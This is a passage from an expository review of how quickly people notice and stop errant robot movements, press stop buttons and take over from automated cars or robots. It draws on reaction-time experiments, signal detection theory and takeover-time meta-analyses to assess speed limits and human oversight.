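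Certification covers the chance that a safety function fails to enforce its limit, not whether the installer entered the right limit. A speed monitor certified to level d will very reliably enforce a limit of 1 m/s, even if the right limit for the person in front of the robot was 0.1 m/s.

For now, a designer can combine the two, using the research filter to adjust the user's commands to avoid obstacles and a safety-rated speed limit to reduce the danger if the filter fails. The stopping rule determines that speed limit. If the only backup is a safety-rated sensor that detects a person 30 cm away and triggers a stop within 0.1 s, an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² may move at up to 1.3 m/s towards someone who is standing still. If the person may also walk towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, they can cover 16 cm before it starts to brake and keep approaching as it slows, so the limit falls to about 0.31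 m/s.

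## How fast people react to a sudden robot movement

The examples so far have allowed 0.5 s for a person to respond to a wrong movement. In experiments with robots, average response times have ranged from about 0.2 s to 1.1 s, depending on whether people could see or feel the robot, where their hands were and what else they were doing. Some bodily reactions are faster, but they rarely stop a machine.

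### Reflexes and voluntary reactions

The table gives typical textbook values for healthy adults. Reflex times run from the stimulus to the first electrical activity in the muscle, and the limb moves a few hundredths of a second later. Voluntary reaction times run from the stimulus until a finger already on the key has pressed it.

| Reaction | Typical time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal stretch reflex in the arm | 20–50 ms | Resists a sudden pull on the muscle |
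| Long-latency stretch reflex | 50–100 ms | Resists the pull more flexibly |
| Startle | 30–100 ms | Closes the eyes, hunches the shoulders, bends the arms |
| Voluntary reaction to a sound or touch | about 150 ms | Whatever the person has prepared to do |
| Voluntary reaction to a light | about 200 ms | Whatever the person has prepared to do |

The spinal reflex is fast because the signal travels only from the muscle to the spinal cord and back. The long-latency reflex also involves the brain and depends on what the person intends. Someone who has decided to resist a pull tenses more strongly than someone who has decided to give way.

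Neither stretch reflex can make an operator press a stop button. If she is watching from a metre away when a robot arm swings the wrong way, neither reflex occurs, because the robot isn't stretching her muscles. If she is wearing the robot or holding its handle, the reflexes stiffen her arm against the movement, but this won't stop a strong motor. People also pull a hand away from something painful, but only after it has hurt them, and by then the first force peak of a collision has usually passed.

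A loud noise that startles a person can trigger a movement they have already prepared, starting it sooner than they could voluntarily. An operator poised over a button might therefore press it unusually fast if the robot made a bang, but most of a robot's wrong movements are quiet.

The voluntary reaction times are also close to the best case, because the person being tested knows which signal will come and has only one response to make. An operator has to recognise a wrong movement among many correct ones, and may have to choose between pressing a button, pushing the joystick and stepping back.

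### Clenching and letting go

An enabling switch could avoid some of this delay, since it stops the robot whether a startled person lets go or clenches. The manual page *Operation of enabling switches* reproduces a note from the American robot standard that refers to tests showing both reactions. *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, by the switch manufacturer IDEC, adds that nobody can predict which reaction will occur. Neither page gives response times or the share of people who reacted each way.

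There is some evidence that people clench their hands when a robot moves suddenly. In *Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2015), people guided a laser spot along a path with an exoskeleton, a robot worn on the arm. At intervals the exoskeleton pushed the spot off the path, and people tightened their grip on the handle about 0.2 s before they pushed back. When they chose to leave the path themselves, they pushed about 0.3 s before their grip changed.

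A tightening grip therefore seems to be an early and fairly specific sign of surprise. But Tran and colleagues link it to an automatic response that stops objects from slipping out of the hand, and it occurred when the handle itself moved. An operator's pendant does not move when a robot arm a metre away moves unexpectedly. The operator may still clench it because she is startled, but nothing would trigger the anti-slip response.

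The clench also has to be hard enough to stop the robot. *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, by Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues, describes two IDEC switches that need about 3 N to reach the middle position and about 15 N or 25 N to go past it. The gap is deliberate because an operator may hold the switch all day, and a smaller gap would stop the robot whenever her grip varied. But the robot keeps running if an alarmed operator squeezes with only 10 N. Tran and colleagues' sensor recorded grip as a voltage, so their results cannot show whether a typical clench would exceed the 15 N or 25 N threshold.

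Some people neither release the switch nor squeeze it harder. Kirschner and colleagues looked for freezing as well as jerking away as signs of startle and surprise in their videos. If a hand freezes while gripping with 3 N, the switch stays in its middle position. A person who has not noticed the movement has no reason to change their grip, which is why Epson's *Enable Switch* warns that the switch protects only if the operator can notice the danger.

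Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, tried to remove the human decision. He put a stop button on the robot's arm and had people rest a hand on it, expecting the arm to press the button against the hand when it moved towards them. But people could not hold a hand still in the air, so they leaned on the arm and the hand moved with it. They pressed the button deliberately instead, slightly sooner than they pressed a button held in the hand. The direction of the movement made no difference, though it should have if the arm had been pressing the button.

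### When the robot moves the wrong way

The Japanese 14 cm/s recommendation is based on the measurement closest to an enabling switch. In a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, each person pressed a button on a pendant to make a robot rise, but the robot moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. This fault was realistic, since pushing the wrong control was a common cause in a Swedish study of 15 robot accidents.

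Helander and Karwan report that people stopped the robot by releasing the button, on average 0.53 s after it began to move. (In a shorter paper with John Etherton from the same year, they describe people pressing a stop button, so the time would include more hand movement.) The time two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 s, in which a robot moving at 14 cm/s travels just under 20 cm. According to the Japanese guidance, the robot would therefore not reach an operator's face, which might be 20 to 30 cm away during programming.

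This calculation leaves only a few millimetres for the robot to brake. The two figures also imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 s, almost as large as the average. The times therefore cannot have followed a bell curve, which would have included negative times. On a bell curve, about 2 per cent of responses would take longer than 1.42 s, but for a distribution of unknown shape, the share could be as high as 20 per cent. The result also came from only 11 people: seven male students, three women and one person whom the report calls "aged".

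*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) reports a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. Each man watched a robot arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times. In three of these movements, which came at random, the arm overshot the target and the man had to hit an emergency button.

| Arm speed | Average overrun | Approximate response time |
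|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 6 cm | 400 ms |
| 25 cm/s | about 7.5 cm | 310 ms |
| 45 cm/s | 10.9 cm | 250 ms |

When the arm's speed tripled, the overrun less than tripled, because people responded sooner to a faster arm. The overruns fit a straight line equal to about 3.5 cm plus the distance the arm travels in 0.16 s. Perhaps the men had to see the arm go about 3.5 cm too far before they recognised the error, which takes longer when the arm is slow. This split between distance and time is only approximate, since 0.16 s would be very quick for seeing a movement and hitting a button.

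Slowing a robot down therefore helps less than simple multiplication suggests, at least when people rely on their eyes. In this experiment, going from 25 to 15 cm/s saved only about 1.5 cm, though the slower arm would also hit more gently.

### Noticing by sight, sound or touch

Fukaya's experiments compared reactions by sight, hearing and touch. In a preliminary series, people struck a key when they noticed a small industrial robot start to move at an unpredictable moment. With the robot 50 cm away, they took 612 ms on average if they watched it and 894 ms if they could only hear it. With a hand on its arm, they took 494 ms. The quiet motors slowed reactions to sound and also made movements easy to miss. In a room about as noisy as an office, people relying on hearing missed 30 per cent of the movements at 50 cm and half of them at 150 cm.

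When people felt the movement, they reacted in about 0.4 s, with no clear difference between robot speeds of 16, 86 and 163 mm/s. This fits the explanation of the pilot experiment above, because people with a hand on the robot arm feel even a slow start almost immediately, while people who are only watching need to see it move some distance first.

For the main experiment, Fukaya used a larger robot that could have injured someone, so he moved its arm close to the limit of its range and seated participants outside it. Nine participants were aged 64 to 75 and four were aged 22 to 24. They held the stop button in one hand. In some trials they also read numbers aloud from a screen, and in the hardest ones they had to add one to every digit. Fukaya measured reaction time from the start of the robot's movement to the completed button press.

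| How they noticed, and what else they did | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Sight, no other task | 263 ms | 237 ms |
| Touch, reading numbers | 296 ms | 225 ms |
| Sight, reading numbers | 377 ms | 310 ms |
| Touch, mental arithmetic | 440 ms | 292 ms |

When people had nothing else to do, the small difference in reaction time between the age groups was not statistically significant. A second task slowed the older group more than the students. But the older people varied greatly, and three of the nine were as quick as the students, so an employer could not infer from age alone whether someone would react in time.

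Fukaya attributes the advantage of touch to its effect on attention. People look at their work, so a robot that starts to move at the edge of their vision is a weak signal, while a push against the hand interrupts them. One participant said the movement carried their body along. This is encouraging for hand-guided robots and exoskeletons, whose users feel every movement. Someone who steers an assistive arm with an ordinary joystick can't feel the arm move, so they have to watch it.

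How soon people move out of the way may depend less on the work they are doing. In *Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes* (Hattori, Yamada and colleagues, 2014), a robot suddenly moved a sharp tool towards the eyes of a person facing it. How soon people began to avoid the tool depended on how far away it started, but not on the type of work they were doing. Perhaps an object approaching the eyes captures attention in a way that an arm moving sideways does not. Most participants also differed from one another in their combination of reaction time and speed of movement.

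Ducking protects only the person who ducks, and only if she can. It also leaves the robot moving.

### Reaching the button

Helander and colleagues estimate the time for the hand's movement with Fitts' law, which describes how long people need to reach a target. In the version they use,

time = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

where *D* is the distance to the button, *S* is its size, and *I* is a constant of about 70 to 120 ms. For a button 4 cm wide and 30 cm away, the logarithm is 3, so the movement takes 0.21 to 0.36 s. Doubling the distance adds roughly one more *I*.

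In Fukaya's preliminary experiments, people with a hand on the robot's arm responded to a sudden movement in 390 ms if their other hand was touching the button and in 718 ms if it was not. When they read a book while waiting two to three minutes for the robot to move, the times rose to 608 and 922 ms. Having the hand away from the button added about a third of a second in both cases.

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested ten positions and two sizes of stop button with 12 men aged 21 to 30. Each man rested three fingers on a touch pad while he watched an industrial robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, he lifted his fingers and pressed the button. The timer started when his fingers left the pad, so it measured the time his hand took to reach the button but not the time he took to notice the robot's movement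 and decide to respond.

The average travel time ranged from 0.110 s for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 s for a small one on the left side. The front was faster because the hand could move in one direction, while it had to change direction to reach a button on the side or top. With the worst button position, the robot moves about 1.5 cm farther than with the best at 25 cm/s, and about 6 cm farther at 1 m/s.

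Button size mattered much less than Fitts' law predicts. For a hand that starts 10 cm away, reducing the diameter from one inch to half an inch should add 64 to 110 ms according to the formula, but it added only 2 to 17 ms in Collins's results. Fitts' law describes careful aiming, whereas the men could presumably slap at a raised button without aiming carefully. The formula may therefore overestimate the time for short emergency movements.

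### Deciding to stop

A person can fail to prevent an accident by deciding too late to stop the robot, or by seeing the movement and deciding that nothing is wrong. Helander and colleagues add the probabilities of these two failures to get the total risk. They analyze the second using signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a meaningful signal from similar-looking noise.

Suppose each movement looks suspicious to some degree. Dangerous movements look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The operator sets a threshold and stops the robot whenever a movement exceeds it. If she lowers the threshold, she misses fewer dangerous movements but interrupts more safe ones. In signal detection theory, her sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Better lighting or training can increase it.

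The best threshold depends on how rare danger is and what each mistake costs:

β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a needless stop)/(cost of a missed danger)

Here *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, and each cost includes the forgone benefit of the right decision. The operator should stop the robot when a dangerous movement is more than β times as likely as a safe one to look like the movement she sees.

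The following table assumes that one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and uses two invented levels of sensitivity. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both dangerous and safe movements.

| A missed danger counts as | β | Obvious danger (*d*′ = 4): missed | Obvious danger: needless stops | Subtle danger (*d*′ = 2): missed | Subtle danger: needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
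| 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop | 1 | 2% | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| 100 times as bad | 10 | 8% | 0.5% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 10 times as bad | 100 | 20% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The percentages refer to dangerous and safe movements respectively. An operator may behave as if an injury were only ten times as bad as a stopped line if a stop ruins a batch, takes half an hour to clear and earns her a reprimand, while most suspicious movements turn out to be harmless. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep the line moving can push the threshold too high. Managers can lower it through instructions and feedback, for example by never criticising someone for a needless stop.

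People adjust their thresholds less than the theory recommends. When danger is very rare, this should lead them to stop the robot somewhat more often than the formula implies, but they still miss a larger share of dangers than when danger is common.

The theory assumes that an operator judges each movement once, but she watches it develop over time. A high threshold therefore delays her reaction as well as making her more likely to miss the danger. If the arm is leaving its path at 25 cm/s and she waits until it is 10 cm off instead of 3.5 cm, her hand starts moving 0.26 s later.

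*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes such a decision. A dancer moved with a robot arm while a colleague held her hand over a red stop button. The colleague watched the arm intently and pressed the button when the end of the arm came close to the dancer's thigh. Someone in the audience commented that it had been very close. The colleague said afterwards that she had worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was enjoying the performance. She had also been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly, which practice could have prevented. We can't tell from one case whether her reluctance delayed her, but she was clearly worried about stopping the robot needlessly, even though she had nothing to do except watch.

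*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* (Etherton and colleagues, 1988) measured how often nine young men failed to respond to an unexpected movement of a robot arm, as well as how far the arm overran. The experiment varied the arm's speed, its visual contrast and the cost of the decision. Studies that report only the average time of successful stops leave out these failures to respond.

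### What the times mean for the 250 mm/s limit

The next table shows how far a robot would travel during the measured response times at the Japanese and American speed limits of the 1980s and at a higher speed. The distances exclude braking and assume that response time does not change with the robot's speed.

| Measured response | Time | Travel at 14 cm/s | Travel at 25 cm/s | Travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
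| Fukaya, touch only, button in hand, average of all 13 people | 0.22 s | 3 cm | 6 cm | 22 cm |
| Sugimoto, average | 0.53 s | 7 cm | 13 cm | 53 cm |
| Fukaya, older group with mental arithmetic, average plus three standard deviations | 0.86 s | 12 cm | 22 cm | 86 cm |
| Fukaya, reading, hand away from button, average | 0.92 s | 13 cm | 23 cm | 92 cm |
| Sugimoto, average plus two standard deviations | 1.42 s | 20 cm | 35.5 cm | 142 cm |

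At 250 mm/s, someone whose face is 25 cm from the tool has enough time to stop it if she responds as fast as the average person in Sugimoto's experiment. If she is reading and has to reach for the button, the tool has about 2 cm left in which to brake. If she responds as slowly as the slow response in that experiment, the tool hits her. The 250 mm/s limit is therefore reasonable for an attentive operator with her hand on the control, but the experiments do not show that it protects everyone.

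In the welding plant that Helander and Karwan studied, the operators taught the robot at only 0.7 to 2 cm/s, so it would have moved less than 3 cm even during the 1.42 s response. But the robot could move between welds at up to 38 cm/s. The operators reported one close call, when a power disruption made the arm drop suddenly during programming. An operator who cleaned the welding tip could not reach the emergency stop from where he stood, however quickly he reacted.

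Operators also misjudge the danger of slow robots. Helander and Karwan describe experiments by Mitsuo Nagamachi in which students stood at the closest distance they considered safe while an arm approached. For an arm moving at 14 cm/s, the median distance was 1.3 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.09 s. At 46 cm/s, the median was 19.5 cm, which it would cover in 0.42 s. Neither distance would have left enough time for the average response in Sugimoto's experiment. In another test, the students considered it completely safe to pick up a part from beneath an arm that paused for three or four seconds. Nagamachi disagreed because a person cannot know why a robot has stopped or when it will continue.

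Helander and Karwan suspect that students gave these answers partly because they were in a laboratory, where they had little reason to think a professor would let a robot hit them. Still, the results suggest that people may stand closer to a slower robot and so lose the extra reaction time that a low speed limit gives them.

For the larger robot in his experiment, Fukaya calculated that a runaway movement at about 1 m/s would reach someone half a metre away in 0.5 s. With three standard deviations allowed for slow responses, both age groups would need about 0.5 s if they were only watching. If they were doing mental arithmetic, the younger group would need 0.56 s and the older group 0.86 s. He concluded that relying on human reactions alone was dangerous, and that even young people could not escape the fastest robots of the time, which reached 6 m/s.

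### Who took part, and what they expected

The experiments were small. Helander and colleagues' and Etherton's had nine participants each, Sugimoto's had 11, Collins's had 12, and Fukaya's main one had 13. If one operator in twenty is dangerously slow, a random group of nine has a 63 per cent chance of including none. The groups were also not random samples. Helander's, Etherton's and Collins's participants were all men, and most of the others were students or healthy pensioners. None of the studies tested people with the limited hand function that many users of assistive arms have.

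The participants also expected malfunctions. Collins told his participants that the robot was new and prone to malfunctions, and each practised 20 emergency stops before he measured another 60. In the pilot experiment, more than one movement in ten went wrong. According to signal detection theory, people who see errors this often will set a much lower threshold than an operator whose robot has worked properly for months. Fukaya makes a similar point about rare events and mentions that inspection managers mix in defective items to keep inspectors alert. Unannounced stop drills might also keep robot operators alert.

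Real danger could make people react faster than they did in these experiments. Collins's participants stood behind a plywood barrier, and Fukaya found that his small robot hardly seemed threatening. But fear can also make a person freeze or reach for the wrong control. On balance, the published times are probably too short for an operator who does not expect a fault, especially if she has been watching for hours.

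No study published between 2020 and 2026 seems to have repeated these stop-button experiments with modern robots and a broader group of people. Recent studies have examined different questions. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a small humanoid walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s and asked them to click a mouse when it reached the limit of what felt comfortable. A fifth of people would already have intervened when the robot was 0.88 to 1.47 m away, depending on how it held its arms. At that speed, it would have taken another 2.2 to 3.7 s to reach them. People who may stop a robot simply because it feels too close can therefore act seconds before it reaches them. This finding applies to a steady approach that they can watch from the start, and does not show how they would respond to a sudden lunge.

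A robot might respond sooner if it could detect a person's alarm without waiting for her to press anything. In a case study with five people, *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) used video of their faces to detect robot errors. On average, their expressions changed 0.02 s before the moment the researchers marked as the start of an error, because people sometimes anticipated it. The timing varied by more than two seconds. The software took about six seconds to detect the error, far longer than any of the button presses above.

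## How long it takes to resume control after watching

To press a stop button, an operator has to notice that something is wrong and move her hand. Taking over the steering after watching an automatic system involves more steps. The operator has to look back at the machine if she was reading, understand what it is doing, choose an action, get her hands on the controls and make the first useful movement.

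*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from automated cars. It treats a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position across situations, but the time they need to understand the situation and decide what to do varies much more.

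Understanding a situation has three stages. A user who looks up from her book at a robot arm first sees a cup in the gripper, then realises that the arm is tilting it, and finally foresees that the tea will reach the rim in about a second. Until that last stage, she doesn't know how urgent the problem is.

### Why watching prepares people badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation makes operators worse at taking over. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operators' manual skills fade from disuse, and they have not followed the process closely enough to know its current state. They also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator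 training, because their operators get the least practice.

Watching is also hard to sustain. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report its rare double steps. They missed roughly one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. The supervisor of a robot that works properly for months has far fewer events to detect than Mackworth's subjects did.

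A person who steers a machine keeps learning about it because she sees how it responds to each correction. A supervisor loses this feedback. Shared control preserves some of it, since the user still contributes to the motion. But if the assistance is very good, she may push the joystick only roughly in the right direction and stop noticing how much the controller corrects.

### Takeover times in driving

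Most measurements of takeover time come from driving. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They extracted 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s and a standard deviation of 1.45 s.

Takeover time depends on how quickly drivers think they have to act as well as on how quickly they can. The longest average was about 20 s, but those drivers had a 60 s countdown and could have taken over sooner. The shortest average was 0.87 s, for people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. Drivers took 2.25 s on average in urgent situations and 3.95 s when there was little urgency.

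People use only part of any extra warning time to take over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with 3 s of warning took over after 2.07 s on average, while drivers with 15 s took 3.08 s. This left the second group about 12 s to deal with the problem, compared with about 1 s for the first.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. These comparisons give better evidence of cause and effect because the participants, equipment and scenario stay largely the same.

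| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s* |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a light alone | −1.41 s* |
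| Vibration instead of a light alone | −1.41 s* |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

A driver watching a film on a fixed screen only has to look up. If she is holding a phone, she also has to put it down and move her arms, which adds far more time than the film does. Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers resumed control. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

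Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. Takeover times on the road can be quite different. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. If the drivers were mostly professional test drivers, who watch the road because they expect failures, ordinary owners would probably take longer.

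### Why averages understate the danger

Takeover times have a long tail, with some drivers taking several times longer than average to resume control. These slow drivers cause most collisions during takeovers, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how slow they are.

Takeover times also vary more when the average is longer. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and the standard deviation. A change that adds a second to the average therefore tends to add more than a second to the slowest responses.

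The next table illustrates this with three groups from Liang and colleagues' review. The last two columns are calculated, not observed. The calculations assume that the logarithm of takeover time follows a bell curve. This assumption produces the long tail.

| Group | Average | Standard deviation | Time that 1 in 100 would exceed | Share slower than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, urgent, light and vibration | 1.88 s | 0.80 s | 4.5 s | 0.03% |
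| Older drivers talking on the phone, urgent, medium traffic | 3.25 s | 1.41 s | 7.8 s | 2% |
| Older drivers reading, not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 10.3 s | 8% |

The average time in the third group is a little over twice that in the first, but the share slower than 7 s is more than 200 times as large. Some of the older readers may have been slow because they had no need to hurry, so the slowest times would probably be shorter in a real emergency. The calculation does not cover drivers who have fallen asleep, because no smooth curve fitted to the times of alert people can predict theirs.

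The averages also leave out drivers who never took over, just as average stop-button times leave out people who never pressed the button. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a generally safe time budget.

Researchers have nevertheless recommended time budgets, which range from 5 to 15 s in Liang and colleagues' review. Many experiments use 7 s, although drivers in the study that popularized this value still understood the situation poorly after such a short warning. In another study, elderly participants preferred 45 s to 15 s.

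No single time budget can suit every driver, so Liang and colleagues, in the published version of their review, propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. Too long a buffer can also be harmful, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may dismiss it as a false alarm. An adaptive budget would therefore need to predict each driver's takeover time well, even when that driver is unusually slow.

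### When the system fails silently

A takeover request signals when the driver should take over. In a silent failure, the system does not detect the failure or cannot report it, so the driver has to notice it without a warning.

In experiments that tested takeovers both with and without a request, the request shortened takeover time by 0.58 s. Across all experiments, however, the average was longer with a request (2.75 s) than without one (2.40 s), probably because the studies without requests mostly involved partial automation, in which drivers have to keep watching the road. The comparison within experiments is more convincing because it does not mix these drivers with drivers who were free to look away.

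Even so, 0.58 s probably underestimates the time lost to a silent failure. When there is no takeover request, researchers measure from a visible event, such as a car braking ahead. Many robot faults have no such event. If an assistive arm drifts off its path at 2 cm/s and its user notices only when the error reaches 5 cm, 2.5 s have passed before she begins to take over.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. In three of them, the robot eventually got stuck, which was easy to see. In the fourth, it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this, because the robot still looked busy. The mistake would only have wasted time, but a supervisor could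 overlook a dangerous one for the same reason.

### Control after the takeover

A driver can take over quickly and still crash. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who had little warning or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time may therefore indicate an emergency.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the first seconds after a takeover. Its 41 participants, aged 20 to 35, sat in a real car cockpit surrounded by projected traffic. The car drove itself at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane while they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read. A warning came 4, 6, 8 or 10 s before the roadworks. Participants took control by pressing the brake, and then had to slow down and move into a lane with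 slower traffic.

Each person did this 32 times. Sun and colleagues' figures imply about 349 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or 27 per cent. The participants were young and rested, had practised for 15 minutes, and knew that another request would come within a few minutes. Real drivers may take more care than people in a simulator, where a crash has no consequences. A system that records only whether the driver pressed the brake would have counted the takeovers that ended in collisions as successful.

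Sun and colleagues then built a model to predict the collisions. It simulates a driver who misjudges distances, overweights objects that approach quickly, and acts up to 2 s late. These limitations vary in strength from person to person and from moment to moment, so the model estimates them during the takeover. It simulates 20 drivers with different limitations, gives more weight to those that best match the last half second of real driving, and uses the resulting estimate to predict the next 3 s.

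The next table shows how often the model and two simpler methods gave a warning in a sample of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before the collision | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that adapts to the driver | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without the limitations | 41.5% | 12% | 0% |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22% | 19.5% | 15% |

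The adaptive model clearly does better, but a sample of only collisions cannot show how often it would give a false alarm. A warning one second ahead would also be of little use to the driver, who needs longer than that, though it could help an automatic system that brakes or corrects the steering.

To check whether the estimated limitations were real, Sun and colleagues compared them with the drivers' eye movements. When the model estimated that a driver was unsure of distances, the driver's gaze was also unusual in most cases. But under their criteria, one gaze measure alone marked about a third of all moments as unusual, and any overlap counted as a match, so some of the agreement must be due to chance.

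### What robot studies measure

Researchers seem to have published far fewer takeover times for robots than for driving. Robot studies have more often measured when operators choose to step in, how well they do the task afterwards, or how often they take over.

Jiang and colleagues measured the first of these. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Waiting was often the better choice. Novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone, whereas intermediate and experienced operators improved on the robot's own performance. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators' 6.8.

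The published statistics imply that intervention times had a standard deviation of almost two minutes, even among people with similar experience in the same tunnel. Differences in reaction time are far smaller than this, so the intervention times mainly reflect when people judged that the robot needed help. Each person could intervene only once per tunnel, which may have made some wait. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

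Regaining physical control of a robot can itself cause an accident. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with a two-armed robot with 56 joints in its arms and hands. Operators wore finger-tracking gloves and pressed a pedal to take over. If the robot was gripping a drill while the operator's hand was open, switching directly to the operator's hand position made the robot's hand jump open, often dropping the drill or releasing its trigger.

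Li and colleagues solved this by having the robot copy only the changes in the operator's hand position after the takeover. If her hand stays still, so does the robot's. In a task with a small clip, this method reduced the sudden change in the command by 99.8 per cent. Drivers rarely have this problem, because the steering wheel is where the automation left it.

Surgical robots provide little evidence on takeovers, perhaps because they usually have no automation to take over from. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that most commercial systems still have no autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* says that surgeons keep the authority to take over in an emergency. Surgeons know where the instruments are when they have moved them throughout the operation, but they would not if the robot had been stitching by itself for ten minutes.

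The driving figures don't transfer directly to robots. Drivers have usually practised with a steering wheel and pedals for years, and the road limits what they can sensibly do. A user of a robot arm may have to control seven joints with a two-axis joystick, and the arm can approach her from any direction. Some patterns probably carry over, though the size of the effects could be quite different. A robot operator who is looking elsewhere should notice a sound sooner than a light, and one who is holding a phone should take longer to reach the controls.

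### Remote operators and communication delay

A remote operator sees the robot's movements after a delay, and her commands take time to reach it. This round-trip delay affects a stop command only once. If the delay is 0.3 s, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 30 cm before it starts to brake. When the operator steers by hand, the delay affects every correction, because she has to decide on the next movement before she can see the result of the last one.

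In *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System "NeuRobot" in Neurosurgery*, operators repeated a task with a surgical robot at several delays. The study measured how long the whole task took, not how long operators took to take over.

| Added delay | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 s | 63.5 s |
| 100 ms | 62 s | 60 s |
| 300 ms | 73 s | 66 s |
| 500 ms | 96 s | 82 s |
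| 700 ms | 157 s | 107 s |

Delays of up to 300 ms made little difference once people had practised. At 700 ms, the third session took 43.5 s longer than without a delay, which is about 62 times the delay itself. The experiment was small, with a sample of four for the condition without a delay, but the results suggest that a person who takes over a robot through a slow connection may need much longer to control it well than to make her first input.

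Remote operators also cannot hear the machine or feel it move, and *Introducing ROADS* (2025) lists this loss among the main human factors in remote operation. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) compares earlier experiments and finds few user studies with real vehicles.

A remote operator may have to confirm a notification, connect to the vehicle and assess the situation before she can take over, according to the experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). She takes over only if the vehicle has reached a safe state, so she has time for these steps, as with a delivery robot that stops before it sends a request for help.

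An operator who looks after several robots may be busy with one when another needs her. Suppose that each of ten delivery robots needs her for two minutes an hour, at random times. She is then busy a third of the time, and a robot waits about 30 s on average before she can look at it. With 20 robots, the average wait rises to about two minutes, so it hardly matters whether she needs two or four seconds to take over.

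Designers can reduce the waiting by making robots request help less often. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) let people guide a pavement robot with short instructions or a path drawn on the video image, which reduced takeovers by more than 44 per cent. But if takeovers become rarer, operators get less practice at them, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Driving one robot by hand also takes attention away from the others. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of search and rescue missions, an operator called it "not a good idea when you've got multiple robots running around". *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) measured how monitoring slows manual work. People moved rocks with a robot arm, either with a joystick or by selecting targets with their eyes while the system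 did the rest. Adding a monitoring task lengthened the joystick work by about 8 per cent more than the eye-controlled work.

### Can better preparation shorten the interval?

Supporters of human takeover can reply that many of these people were badly prepared. Better alerts, training and keeping a hand on the controls should help them resume control faster, and the driving data partly support this.

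A better alert shortens takeover time considerably if the existing one is poor. Replacing a light with a sound or vibration saved 1.41 s on average, but further refinements save less. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adding vibration to a sound saves about 0.35 s. Alerts that indicated the direction of the danger hardly changed the takeover time, though they might help people choose the right response. Alerts help only if the system detects its own failure.

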